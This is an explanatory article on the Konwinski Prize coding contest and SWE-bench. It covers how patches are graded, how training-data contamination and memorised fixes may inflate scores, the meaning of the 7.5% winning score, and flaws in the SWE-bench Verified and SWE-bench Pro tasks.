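# The Konwinski Prize and the testing of AI coding ability on unseen problems

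## What is the K Prize, and how does it keep the answers out of reach?

The Konwinski Prize, or K Prize, is a contest for AI systems that repair software. Teams submit a complete system by a deadline, and the organisers test it on bug reports and feature requests that they collect after the deadline from GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, announced the contest in December 2024 and pays for it himself. Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, hosts it. Konwinski offered $1 million for a score above 90%. The first winner, in 2025, scored about 7.5%.

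The contest is a variant of SWE-bench, a benchmark that Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in October 2023. By late 2024 SWE-bench was a standard test of AI coding, and it was still hard. *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* (Albergotti, 2024) put the top score at 55%. Konwinski admired the benchmark but wondered how its leaderboard would look if nobody could see the problems in advance.

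### How SWE-bench grades a patch

A GitHub issue is a report about a project, usually describing a bug or a missing feature. When a developer resolves one, the code changes often come with a new test, a short program that runs the repaired code and checks the result. SWE-bench builds its questions from these issues, code changes and tests.

Suppose a user of a date-handling library reports that it crashes when given "29 February" without a year. A maintainer fixes the code and adds a test to check that the library returns a sensible date for that string. To turn this into a task, the benchmark's builders restore the project to its state just before the fix. The AI system receives the user's report and this version of the code, but not the maintainer's test. It has to write a patch, which is a list of lines to delete and lines to add.

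A script grades each patch by applying it to the snapshot, adding the maintainer's tests and running them. Some of these tests, like the one for 29 February, failed on the old code and pass with the maintainer's fix. Others passed both before and after the fix, and they catch patches that fix one thing but break another. The task counts as solved only if every test passes, so a patch that fixes the crash but breaks 28 February gets no credit. A system's score on SWE-bench is the share of tasks it solves.

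Grading is cheap and consistent because nobody reads the patch, but a test written for one fix can fail a different, equally good one, for instance by checking the exact wording of an error message that the issue never mentioned. Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast on AI engineering, reported in 2026 on an OpenAI review of 138 suspect tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality in 2024. In 49 of them the tests were so narrow that working patches failed, and in 26 the tests covered features that the problem description didn't mention. Using newer issues doesn't fix this, and a test set built the same way will have the same fault unless somebody checks it by hand.

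The method is convenient because no expert has to write questions. The SWE-bench team searched the histories of 12 popular Python projects for fixes that closed an issue and came with tests. They ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. Anyone can repeat the search on a later period of GitHub's history, and the K Prize depends on this.

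### Two routes to contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or their answers. When he announced the prize, Konwinski named two ways this could happen with SWE-bench.

SWE-bench publishes its test set. A system cannot see the maintainers' tests while it works on a task, but anyone can download them along with the correct patches and train a model on them before entering the leaderboard.

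A model can also learn the answers without anyone acting in bad faith. SWE-bench's tasks come from public repositories (stores of a project's code and its history), which companies also use to train language models. If a model was trained on a recent copy of the date library, its training data included the corrected code. Given the old version and the complaint about 29 February, it may reproduce the correction from memory. Keeping the test set secret would not help much, since the answers are in the projects themselves. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) points out that many of the benchmark's issues are older than the training cutoffs of several models, the dates at which their training data ends. According to Latent Space, OpenAI gave this kind of exposure as one of its reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in 2026.

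The presence of answers in the training data does not prove that a score is too high, and some researchers prefer a definition of contamination that also requires inflated scores. *MLE-bench* (2024), an OpenAI benchmark built from past Kaggle competitions, uses Dekoninck and colleagues' definition of contamination as benchmark performance that is "artificially inflated" and fails to generalise. Winners of Kaggle competitions often discuss their solutions in public, so a model may well have trained on them. *MLE-bench* therefore tested whether GPT-4o did better on competitions whose winning discussions were more familiar to it, and whether it did worse when the instructions were disguised to make each competition harder to recognise. Neither test found evidence of systematic inflation, but this result covers one model from 2024 on data-science problems and does not carry over to bug fixes.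 Arguments about contamination are hard to settle after the fact because someone has to estimate how much a model gained from what it had seen. Konwinski's approach removes the need for that estimate by ensuring that the answers did not exist for the model to see.

### From the announcement to the test set

Konwinski announced the prize at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, by tweeting the offer from the stage. Jimenez, Yang and Kaggle's chief executive, D. Sculley, stood with him. Konwinski's team had adapted SWE-bench's software for collecting tasks and set up the grading on Kaggle's infrastructure, with advice from the two SWE-bench creators.

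Konwinski gave the contest three aims: to measure how AI coders perform "when they can't cheat", to demonstrate a better way of benchmarking, and to advance AI in the open. He chose a competition because of what he had seen as a researcher at Berkeley, where the Netflix Prize, another $1 million contest on real data, inspired his friend Matei Zaharia to create the data-processing system Apache Spark. The two men and others later founded Databricks on Spark.

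Entries closed on 12 March 2025. Konwinski wrote in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that 616 teams had taken part and that his team would now begin collecting the test set. He promised a first batch of winners for 11 June. Nobody could submit anything between those dates. Kaggle had shown a leaderboard during the entry period, but what Konwinski called the "real scores" were to come from the new issues.

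The three-month gap follows from how SWE-bench makes its tasks. An issue can be used only after a developer has fixed it and included tests with the fix, so the organisers had to wait for enough of these issues to accumulate.

### Why the order matters

The K Prize is a fresh-issue test, which means it uses only issues that appeared after the tested system was final. The answers did not exist when the 616 teams handed in their models, so no team could have trained on them, by accident or on purpose. On an ordinary public benchmark, outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word for what went into the training data. A private test set requires less trust, but it can still leak, and testing a commercial model over the internet sends the questions to the company that runs it.

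Kaggle researchers argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) for testing generative models on data that did not exist when the models were trained. They regard contamination and other leaks of test data as the most important and most difficult problem in evaluating these models. They argue that because people competing for money look for leaks, competition hosts have had to develop defences that academic benchmarks, which assume good faith, often lack. One of their examples is the K Prize, which freezes entries for three months. Kaggle's business is hosting competitions, so its staff have an interest in calling them the gold standard, but their central point is about dates, which readers can check independently.

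The issues are new, but every fix is public on GitHub by the time the organisers run the test, so a system with web access could download the maintainer's patch. Kaggle's code competitions generally run without network access, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, and that restriction matters more in a contest like this one than in most.

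To keep hints about the answers out of a model's training data, the issues themselves must be newer than the submission deadline, not just their fixes. For example, a user might file an issue in February, other users might discuss likely causes in the comments, and a maintainer might fix it in April. A model submitted in March cannot have trained on the fix, but it could have trained on a discussion that gives most of the fix away.

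Freezing the entries also leaves the models' familiarity with the projects untouched. A model that trained on a project's code has already met its layout, its naming habits and its old bugs before the new issue arrives. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) acknowledges this about SWE-bench, whose 12 repositories a model has likely seen in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. (It also cites the SWE-bench team's reply that tasks do not get harder with later resolution dates, which one would expect if memory were doing much of the work.)

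Whether this familiarity is a flaw depends on how the score will be used. A maintainer of a famous open-source library benefits from it, since the model will also be familiar with the project when it works on next week's bugs, much as an experienced contributor would be. A company with private code gets no such benefit, so a score from well-known projects probably overstates how well the model would do on its code, even if the issues are new. Drawing tasks from obscure or newly created repositories would guard against this, but that is a separate choice from freezing the entries.

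An entrant could also try to cheat by planting a question. They would have to find an undiscovered bug in a project the test is likely to draw on, train a model on the fix, submit the model, and file both the issue and the fix after the deadline. The plan would work only if the organisers then picked that issue from everything else on GitHub, and it would add just one task to the score, which seems too little to justify the effort.

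Freezing also has a drawback, because an entry cannot use any model released after the deadline. A score announced in June therefore reflects what teams could build in March.

### Open systems, prizes and hardware

The K Prize admits only open-source code and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This excludes the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Entrants don't have to train their own model. They can take an existing one and improve its scaffold, the software that lets the model read files, run commands and retry.

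Konwinski attributes the rule to his love of open source and of the energy that comes from individuals building on each other's work. In his interview with Albergotti, he also said that large companies had been putting data and computing power into ever larger models, and that he saw room for more elegant advances that did not need such scale. He argued that prize money for independent developers would encourage what he called "small AI", and that smaller models would bring more people back into research. He said he was not trying to displace anything, only to "get people to stay up late" working on the problem.

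The rule also lets the organisers freeze each entry, because they can keep a copy of an open-weight model's file. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and the developer can change it at any time, so nobody outside the company could confirm that the model tested in June was the one entered in March.

The million dollars goes to the first system to pass 90%, an offer Konwinski repeated when round one closed. The best entry was to receive at least $50,000 whatever its score. The total pool grew with the top scores, from $100,000 up to $1,225,000, according to figures circulating at the launch. Konwinski asked that the winning systems be open but sought no other rights in them. An online commentator quoted by Albergotti objected that an AI able to do this would be worth "several orders of magnitude more" than the prize. That is surely right, but it matters little if the purpose was,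 as Konwinski said, to draw attention and effort to the problem.

Kaggle supplied the computing power, which helped small teams but capped what any team could run. An unofficial account from the week of the launch lists limits of four Nvidia L4 graphics processors and roughly four to six minutes per problem. Those figures are plausible because Kaggle has used the same set-up elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes a Kaggle mathematics contest in which the winning team had five hours on four L4s for 50 questions, or six minutes each.

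If the K Prize limits were the same, they were severe. An L4 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so four of them have 96. A model with 32 billion parameters, at the usual two bytes per parameter, takes up 64 gigabytes and fits. One with 70 billion needs 140 gigabytes and fits only after compression. DeepSeek's R1, among the strongest open-weight models when entries closed, has 671 billion parameters and would need more than 300 gigabytes even at half a byte each. The system also had to navigate a large codebase, write a patch and check it, all in a few minutes. Teams on the public SWE-bench leaderboard could use any model they liked and run it for as long as they were willing to pay.

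## What does the winning score of 7.5% measure?

Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won the first round with a score of about 7.5% and received $50,000, the minimum the rules promised for the best entry. CLIST, a website that copies the standings of programming contests, dates the K Prize to 23 July 2025, six weeks after Konwinski had expected to announce winners.

The winning score of 7.5% is probably not the share of issues solved, and the leading models did not take part in the competition. The popular reading, however, was that AI systems could solve only about one in thirteen real coding problems once they could no longer rely on memory. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*, for example, reported that "top AI models solved just 7.5% of coding tasks" and presented the low results as a warning to companies building AI software engineers. According to *SWE-bench Goes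 Live!* (2025), the best systems were then scoring above 60% on SWE-bench Verified, so contamination could seem to explain the whole difference.

### Failed patches probably cost points

K Prize scores could fall below zero, whereas the lowest possible SWE-bench score is 0%, for a system that solves nothing. In May 2025, CLIST showed a team in 526th place with a score of −1. On 10 July, before the final result, it showed another team in 332nd place with −0.28. In the final standings, the team in 13th place had 0.00. CLIST describes the scoring rule only as a "custom metric".

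Negative scores make sense if a failed patch costs points and a system may skip an issue when it has no good answer. The simplest rule that fits the standings is:

score = (issues solved − issues failed) ÷ all issues

An issue counts as failed here if the system submits a patch that does not pass the tests. A skipped issue neither adds to the score nor subtracts from it. A system that submits a failing patch for every issue scores −1, the lowest possible score, and a system that submits nothing scores 0.

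The negative scores in the standings show that the score was not simply the share of issues solved, but they do not confirm this exact rule. The −1 could be a default score for entries that crashed, and a different penalty could also produce −0.28.

The difference matters a great deal for the winning score. Suppose the organisers collected 200 issues. Under the rule above, all of these results would give 7.5%:

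| Solved | Failed | Skipped | Share of issues solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 185 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 5 | 175 | 10% | 7.5% |
| 60 | 45 | 95 | 30% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 85 | 15 | 50% | 7.5% |

So the winner would have solved at least 7.5% of the issues. For each patch that failed, the system must have solved one more issue to end up with the same score.

The winner's result was probably closer to the top of the table than the bottom, because the rule rewards caution. If a patch has a probability *p* of passing, submitting it changes the number of points by *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. That is positive only when *p* is above one half. A system that usually fails therefore does badly if it attempts everything. One that solved 36% of the issues and failed the other 64% would score −0.28, the same as the team in 332nd place. (That team could also have solved nothing,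 failed 28% and skipped the rest.)

To finish above zero with a weak model, a team has to find the few issues on which its patch is more likely right than wrong. This is a separate skill from writing patches. Small models often produce a working patch among many attempts, but it is hard to tell which one works. Of the 616 teams that entered, at most 12 finished above the team that scored 0.00. If the rule is right, a system that submitted no patches would have finished near the top.

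Penalising bad patches makes sense because maintainers have to spend time reviewing them, and an AI system that submits nine bad patches for every good one is a nuisance. But SWE-bench does not penalise failure, so scores from the two tests are on different scales. If the system that led SWE-bench with 55% when the contest opened attempted all of the K Prize's issues and solved the same share of them, it would score 55% − 45% = 10%. It could do better by skipping the issues where its confidence was lowest, but much of the apparent drop from 55% to 7.5% could still come from the difference in scoring.

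By the same arithmetic, a system that attempted every issue would have to solve more than 95% of them to score above 90%, the $1 million target.

### How precise is the score?

The precision of the score depends on the number of test issues, which neither Konwinski's posts nor Digital Watch's report gives. With 200 issues and no penalties, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.075 × 0.925 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.037,

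or 3.7 percentage points. The system's success rate over a very large number of similar issues could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. With 100 issues the margin would be 5.2 points, and with 500 it would be 2.3.

Penalties widen the margin, because an issue can then lower the score as well as raise it. If *s* is the share solved, *f* the share failed and *n* the number of issues, the margin is

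1.96 × √((*s* + *f* − (*s* − *f*)²) ÷ *n*).

For a system that solved 20 issues out of 200 and failed 5, the 95% margin of error is 4.8 points. For one that solved 100 and failed 85, it is 13.3 points, which is larger than the score itself.

The system with the highest of several hundred scores was likely both good and lucky in the issues it got, so Rocha de Andrade's entry would probably do slightly worse on a second set. These errors mean that the difference between 7.5% and, say, 10% may mean little, but they are much too small to explain the gap between 7.5% and 60%.

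### The leaderboard used different models, more computing and other issues

Contamination is one possible explanation for that gap, but the K Prize differed from the SWE-bench leaderboard in several other ways, most obviously in the models used. The rules and the hardware kept out the models behind many of the best SWE-bench scores, so the phrase "top AI models" is wrong. Digital Watch's own article says the contest was meant to challenge smaller models.

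Leaderboard teams could also use far more computation on each issue. ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, reported that a single run of its coding agent Trae solved between 60.6% and 62.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agent could run commands and search a map of how the parts of the codebase were connected. For its leaderboard entry, ByteDance ran five independent attempts on each issue, discarded patches that broke existing tests, and had OpenAI's o1 model choose the one most likely to be correct. K Prize entrants could not use o1, and if the unofficial account of the limits is right, they had at most about six minutes per issue.

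Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research organisation, which runs its own tests of AI models, lets a model read and write up to two million new tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) on each issue in the public benchmark. Processing that many in six minutes would require a system to handle more than 5,500 a second, well beyond what four L4 processors could manage with a model of 32 billion parameters. Models rarely need the full allowance, but the working conditions affect their scores. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 and ran key models again, their performance on the same benchmark improved significantly.

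The choice of issues may also have affected the score. SWE-bench Verified is easier to do well on because people removed many of the bad questions. Ninety-three software developers screened the tasks, with three reviewing each one to check that the description was clear and the tests were fair. The K Prize's collection software came from the original, unscreened SWE-bench, so unless Konwinski's team also reviewed the new issues by hand, more of them would have been unclear or impossible.

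Even carefully screened benchmarks contain faulty tasks. Epoch AI has estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have errors. OpenAI's review of suspect tasks, published in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), implies a higher figure, since the faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. If failed patches lose points, a system whose good patch is wrongly rejected misses the credit and also takes the penalty. Under such scoring, if 5–10% of the K Prize's issues had tests that rejected good patches, a perfect programmer who attempted every issue would score between 80% and 90% and would not win the million dollars.

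The new issues could also be harder than the old ones. They might come from larger or less familiar projects, or need changes in more files. The added difficulty would lower scores even for a model that had never seen any of the old answers.

### The case for the popular reading

Contamination may still account for part of the difference. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* describes a benchmark built from newer issues, on which the best system solved 19.25%. The same agent and model solved 43.20% on SWE-bench Verified. This is a much better comparison than K Prize winner against top of the leaderboard, because the system stayed the same. However, the two sets of issues also differed in their projects and screening.

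The K Prize also gave teams good reason to do well. Hundreds of them worked for three months with money at stake, and they could choose any open-weight model that fit within the contest's limits. If small open models had been nearly as good at coding as the public leaderboard suggested AI systems were, some team should have been able to score far above 7.5%, even with a penalty for mistakes. A high score would have been strong evidence against the idea that SWE-bench results were mostly memory, so the contest tested that idea and did not refute it.

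The low winning score is only weak evidence that contamination inflates benchmark scores. The entries used small models with a few minutes per issue and a penalty for failure, so a low score was likely even if contamination was negligible.

The contest also seems to have been hard before anyone had collected a new issue. When entries closed in March 2025, Konwinski wrote that "this is not an easy benchmark" and congratulated the teams that had made it to the Kaggle leaderboard. The score of −1 that CLIST recorded in May was also provisional. If the provisional scores came from issues that existed before the deadline, as the contest's timetable suggests, then many teams were already doing badly on older problems, and fresh issues cannot explain those low scores.

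The pessimistic reading still had some practical value for someone choosing a tool in early 2025. The 60% at the top of the SWE-bench leaderboard would have badly misled a developer who wanted to run an open model on modest hardware and could not check many bad patches. The K Prize's conditions were closer to that developer's, so the low score was useful to them whatever its cause.

### What would isolate contamination?

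To measure the effect of contamination, a researcher would run the same system, with the same time, hardware and scoring rule, on old and new issues of equal difficulty. Both sets should come from the same projects, go through the same screening and need fixes of similar size. If the system then does much better on the old issues, memorization becomes a likely explanation.

Adding a model whose training ended before either set of issues appeared would help, because it could not have seen any of the answers. If it also did better on the old issues, they must be easier in some way that the matching missed, and the researcher could subtract its gap between old and new issues from the first model's.

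Such an experiment needs many issues. Suppose the winning system solved 12% of 200 old issues and 7.5% of 200 new ones, with no penalties. The difference is 4.5 points, but its 95% margin of error is about 5.8 points, so the result would be consistent with no effect. With 1,000 issues in each set, the margin would fall to about 2.6 points, and the same difference would be fairly convincing.

The contest offers a rough version of this comparison, since each team on the final leaderboard could have both a provisional and a final score from the same system. A sharp fall for most of the leading teams would suggest that their models had memorised answers, but it would not prove it, because teams could see their provisional scores while they were still making changes. Some would have kept changes that happened to work on those particular issues, and their scores would fall on any new set, even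 one that was just as old.

### No second round on record

A second round could have answered some of these questions, for instance by allowing more computing time while still using new issues. Konwinski wrote in March 2025 that his team was already working on the next phase and would use what it had learned from the first.

No second round appears to have followed. In April 2026, the updates page of the Laude Institute, a grant-making organisation that Konwinski launched, listed the institute's launch, its first grant recipients and a benchmark of AI systems' command-line skills, but no K Prize results or new round. In May 2026, the institute's terms of use still named KPrize.ai as its site for coding competitions, so it had not formally dropped the contest. The 7.5% therefore remains a single measurement of systems that their developers finished in March 2025, and there is no later K Prize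 score to show how much better open models would do under the same rules.

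## How much do SWE-bench scores owe to contamination?

Contamination probably adds between 5 and 15 percentage points to a strong model's score on SWE-bench Verified. That is enough to change the order of a leaderboard, but it is far smaller than the gap between leaderboard scores and K Prize scores. Nobody has measured the effect directly, so this estimate relies on indirect evidence about how much of the tasks models have memorized and how well they do on newer issues and on disguised versions of the old ones.

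### What models remember

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the company's reasons for no longer reporting scores on a benchmark it had published eighteen months earlier. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` in the web framework Django, although the issue does not ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

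OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorized answers. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the issue, the maintainer's fix and the tests, and had it question the three models over 15 turns, adapting its approach. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed beyond what the question contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the maintainer's fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a complete Django fix from the task's ID alone.

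These cases show that the models had trained on some of the answers, but not how many. A model that can recite a fix when questioned might also have found it without having seen it. As a rough guide to scale, if GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks from memory, they added 6.2 points (31 ÷ 500) to its score. Memory may also have helped on fair tasks, so it could have added more.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) used a simpler test that allows comparison with newer issues. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

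Some of those answers were easy, because 27% of the issues mention the file's location. After removing issues with such hints, Liang and colleagues still found a large difference between old and new:

| Source of the issues | o3 | Average of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 59% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 63% | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50% | 39% |
| Other popular Python projects | 47% | 37% |

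Every model scored 16 to 24 points lower on the newer issues than on SWE-bench Verified. Liang and colleagues concluded that models had memorised particular tasks and become biased towards SWE-bench's 12 projects. Their numbers support the first conclusion better than the second, because on newer issues from those 12 projects the models scored only about two points higher than on issues from other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas.

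A model can also do worse on newer issues without having memorised the answers to older ones. It learns how a project's files were arranged when its training data was collected, and a newer issue may concern a file that did not exist then. In the benchmark itself, a system can search the code, so knowing the right file in advance saves time but is not essential. A 20-point drop in accuracy at naming files therefore probably means a smaller drop in tasks solved.

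The same researchers also looked for memorized code by showing eight models the lines just before each fix and asking them to continue. The share of tasks in which a model exactly reproduced at least one changed passage ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus, though some passages are short enough for a good programmer to match by chance. In a related test, models had to rewrite functions deleted from a file. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's code matched the maintainer's version, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects.

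Anthropic has argued that memorisation does not explain its models' recent gains. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a comment on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. According to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of Anthropic's analysis, a Claude model looked for copied code and distinctive comments to estimate the probability that each patch was memorised. If a task was flagged for any model, Anthropic removed it from every model's score. This method can miss a model that remembers the idea of a fix but writes the code differently. It also tests the difference between two models, so it provides little evidence about any inflation they share.

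### Old issues against new ones

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, compared scores on SWE-bench Verified with scores on issues from March and April 2025. The team, from the cloud company Nebius, collects new tasks from GitHub automatically. It gave every model the same simple scaffold and the same instructions, and ran each one five times. This removes the differences in engineering that make public leaderboards hard to interpret. All seven models in the comparison are open-weight:

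| Model | SWE-bench Verified | March–April 2025 issues | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.7 |

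The models lost between 18% and 46% of their original scores. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 provide the most suggestive evidence of contamination. The later version scored 4.5 points higher on the public benchmark but no higher on the new issues, as one would expect if it had trained on more of the benchmark's answers. However, it scored 2.6 points higher on a batch of issues from January 2025, so the evidence is not strong.

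The new tasks were probably harder to pass for reasons unrelated to memory. People had screened SWE-bench Verified, while software selected the new issues, and Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of theirs may be unclear or unsolvable. They trained a model to judge whether a task's tests were fair, and it agreed with human reviewers 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. The SWE-rebench tasks also came from 169 projects, while those in SWE-bench came from 12.

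The change of projects seems to explain only a few points of the drop from 43.20% to 19.25% in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*. Those scores were for Claude 3.7 Sonnet running in an agent called OpenHands. Of the 1,319 new tasks, 216 came from eight of SWE-bench's own projects. The system solved 22.96% of those and 18.89% of the rest.

That still leaves about 20 points between old and new issues from nominally the same projects, but the mix of projects was very different. Django supplies 850 of the original benchmark's 2,294 tasks (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*) but none of the 216 new ones. About two thirds of the new tasks come from Matplotlib, a plotting library, and Pylint, a tool that checks code for errors.

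The size of the fix matters even more. The system solved 48% of the new tasks where the maintainer's fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those where it changed three or more files. If the old tasks needed smaller fixes on average, that alone could explain much of the gap.

One result in the same study suggests that ordinary exposure to a project's later code does not help a model much. The success rate stayed roughly level for issues created between early 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so it had probably trained on some of the earlier fixes and few or none of the latest. If that training had helped a lot, the model should have solved more of the earlier issues. Exposure to SWE-bench's answers may help more because they also circulate as a dataset and in discussions of the benchmark, giving a model many more chances to learn them.

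A similar comparison is possible for the models of early 2026. The SWE-bench team ran many of them that February with one minimal scaffold. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) lists their scores on SWE-bench Verified, and SWE-rebench (2026) tested seven of the same models on 57 issues from that month:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 issues | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
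| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 64.4% | 8.4 |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 62.8% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 65.3% | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 60.0% | 11.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 12.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 54.6% | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 52.5% | 23.3 |

Each score in the third column is based on only 57 issues, so its margin of error is about 12 or 13 points. The set-ups also differed. GPT-5.2, for example, ran with more reasoning effort on the old tasks than on the new ones. But some SWE-rebench tasks now include the names of functions that the tests call directly, which makes the new issues fairer and the gap smaller.

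The differences between models are more informative than the average drop, because all seven were tested on the same new issues. MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly above Claude Opus 4.6 on the public benchmark and more than ten points below it on the new one. Contamination could explain this, but so could heavy tuning on tasks that resemble SWE-bench, which would raise the public score without any memorised answers.

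### Disguising the old issues

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by using the same bugs twice, once in the original project and once in a version that looked different but worked the same way. Their software renamed files, classes and functions consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also reordered functions within files, rewrote code near the bug and reworded the issue. When the AI system issued a command, the software translated the new names back, so the original tests still worked.

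Scores fell for every model. GPT-5.4-mini went from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell the most, by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization. Its loss across the whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. The models also had to search much more. In one Django task, the number of actions rose from 37 to 217, although the system produced the same patch.

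The disguise might lower scores simply by making code harder to read, since `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of database queries. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues from March 2026 that GPT-5.4-mini could not have seen. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their interpretation, but the numbers are small. If GPT-5.4-mini had lost the same fraction of its score as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and a drop that small could easily go undetected because of random variation.

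Memorised answers do not account for all of the 6 to 11 points that the first three models lost, because renaming stops a model from using its general knowledge of Django as well as its memory of particular fixes. But a model may still recognise a famous bug by its logic, in which case the experiment underestimates the effect of memory. The experiment nonetheless provides the best available estimate because the tasks, tests and scaffold stayed the same.

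### Faulty tasks

Scores can be wrong even when no model has seen the answers. Sometimes the person reporting a bug includes the solution. If the user of the date library had written that changing a particular line stopped the crash, an AI system could copy the change. Tests can also be too weak to catch a wrong patch, or so strict that they reject a good one.

| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
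| The issue gives away the fix | Raises it |
| The tests accept incomplete or wrong patches | Raises it |
| The tests reject correct patches | Lowers it, unless the system remembers what the tests require |

Hints in the issue text probably explain little of the gap between old and new tasks. Liang and colleagues found that 27% of SWE-bench Verified's issues included the location of the faulty file, compared with 26% of newer issues from the same projects. The location is only part of an answer, but there is no sign that older issues were more helpful.

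The main evidence on strict tests is OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One task asks for a feature in Pylint, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation` that isn't mentioned in the issue, so a patch that gives the function another name fails. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

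OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model did not reliably solve, so the 59.4% does not apply to the benchmark as a whole. This selection also made the audit unlikely to find many weak tests, since models tend to pass them.

Contamination also helps more when tests are strict. A system that remembers the Pylint fix can pass by using the name `get_annotation`, which a system that has never seen the fix has little reason to choose. In September 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. It failed about 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible. Memory probably explains part of this, though newer models may also be better at guessing what a maintainer would do, and some of the tasks may have been less difficult than the reviewers thought. Memory cannot help on new issues,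 so equally strict tests lower scores more on new issues than on old ones.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI's questioning method had found fewer and milder signs that models had memorized SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark's 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, and announces that the center will use it for its own dashboard.

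A critic objected the next day in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. Weak tests were the most common grading problem. One task is to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. In another, the project's "is not one of" operator wrongly behaved like "is one of", and the tests require the wrong behaviour, so a correct patch fails. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

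OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, a date given in Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A closer review by AI agents and a researcher classed 200 of them as broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, classed 249 that way. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the review by AI agents did so in 4.1%.

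OpenAI called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically for testing models, and did not recommend another public benchmark to replace SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro had less contamination than its predecessor but still gave unreliable scores, which suggests that using new or unseen issues is not a sufficient fix.

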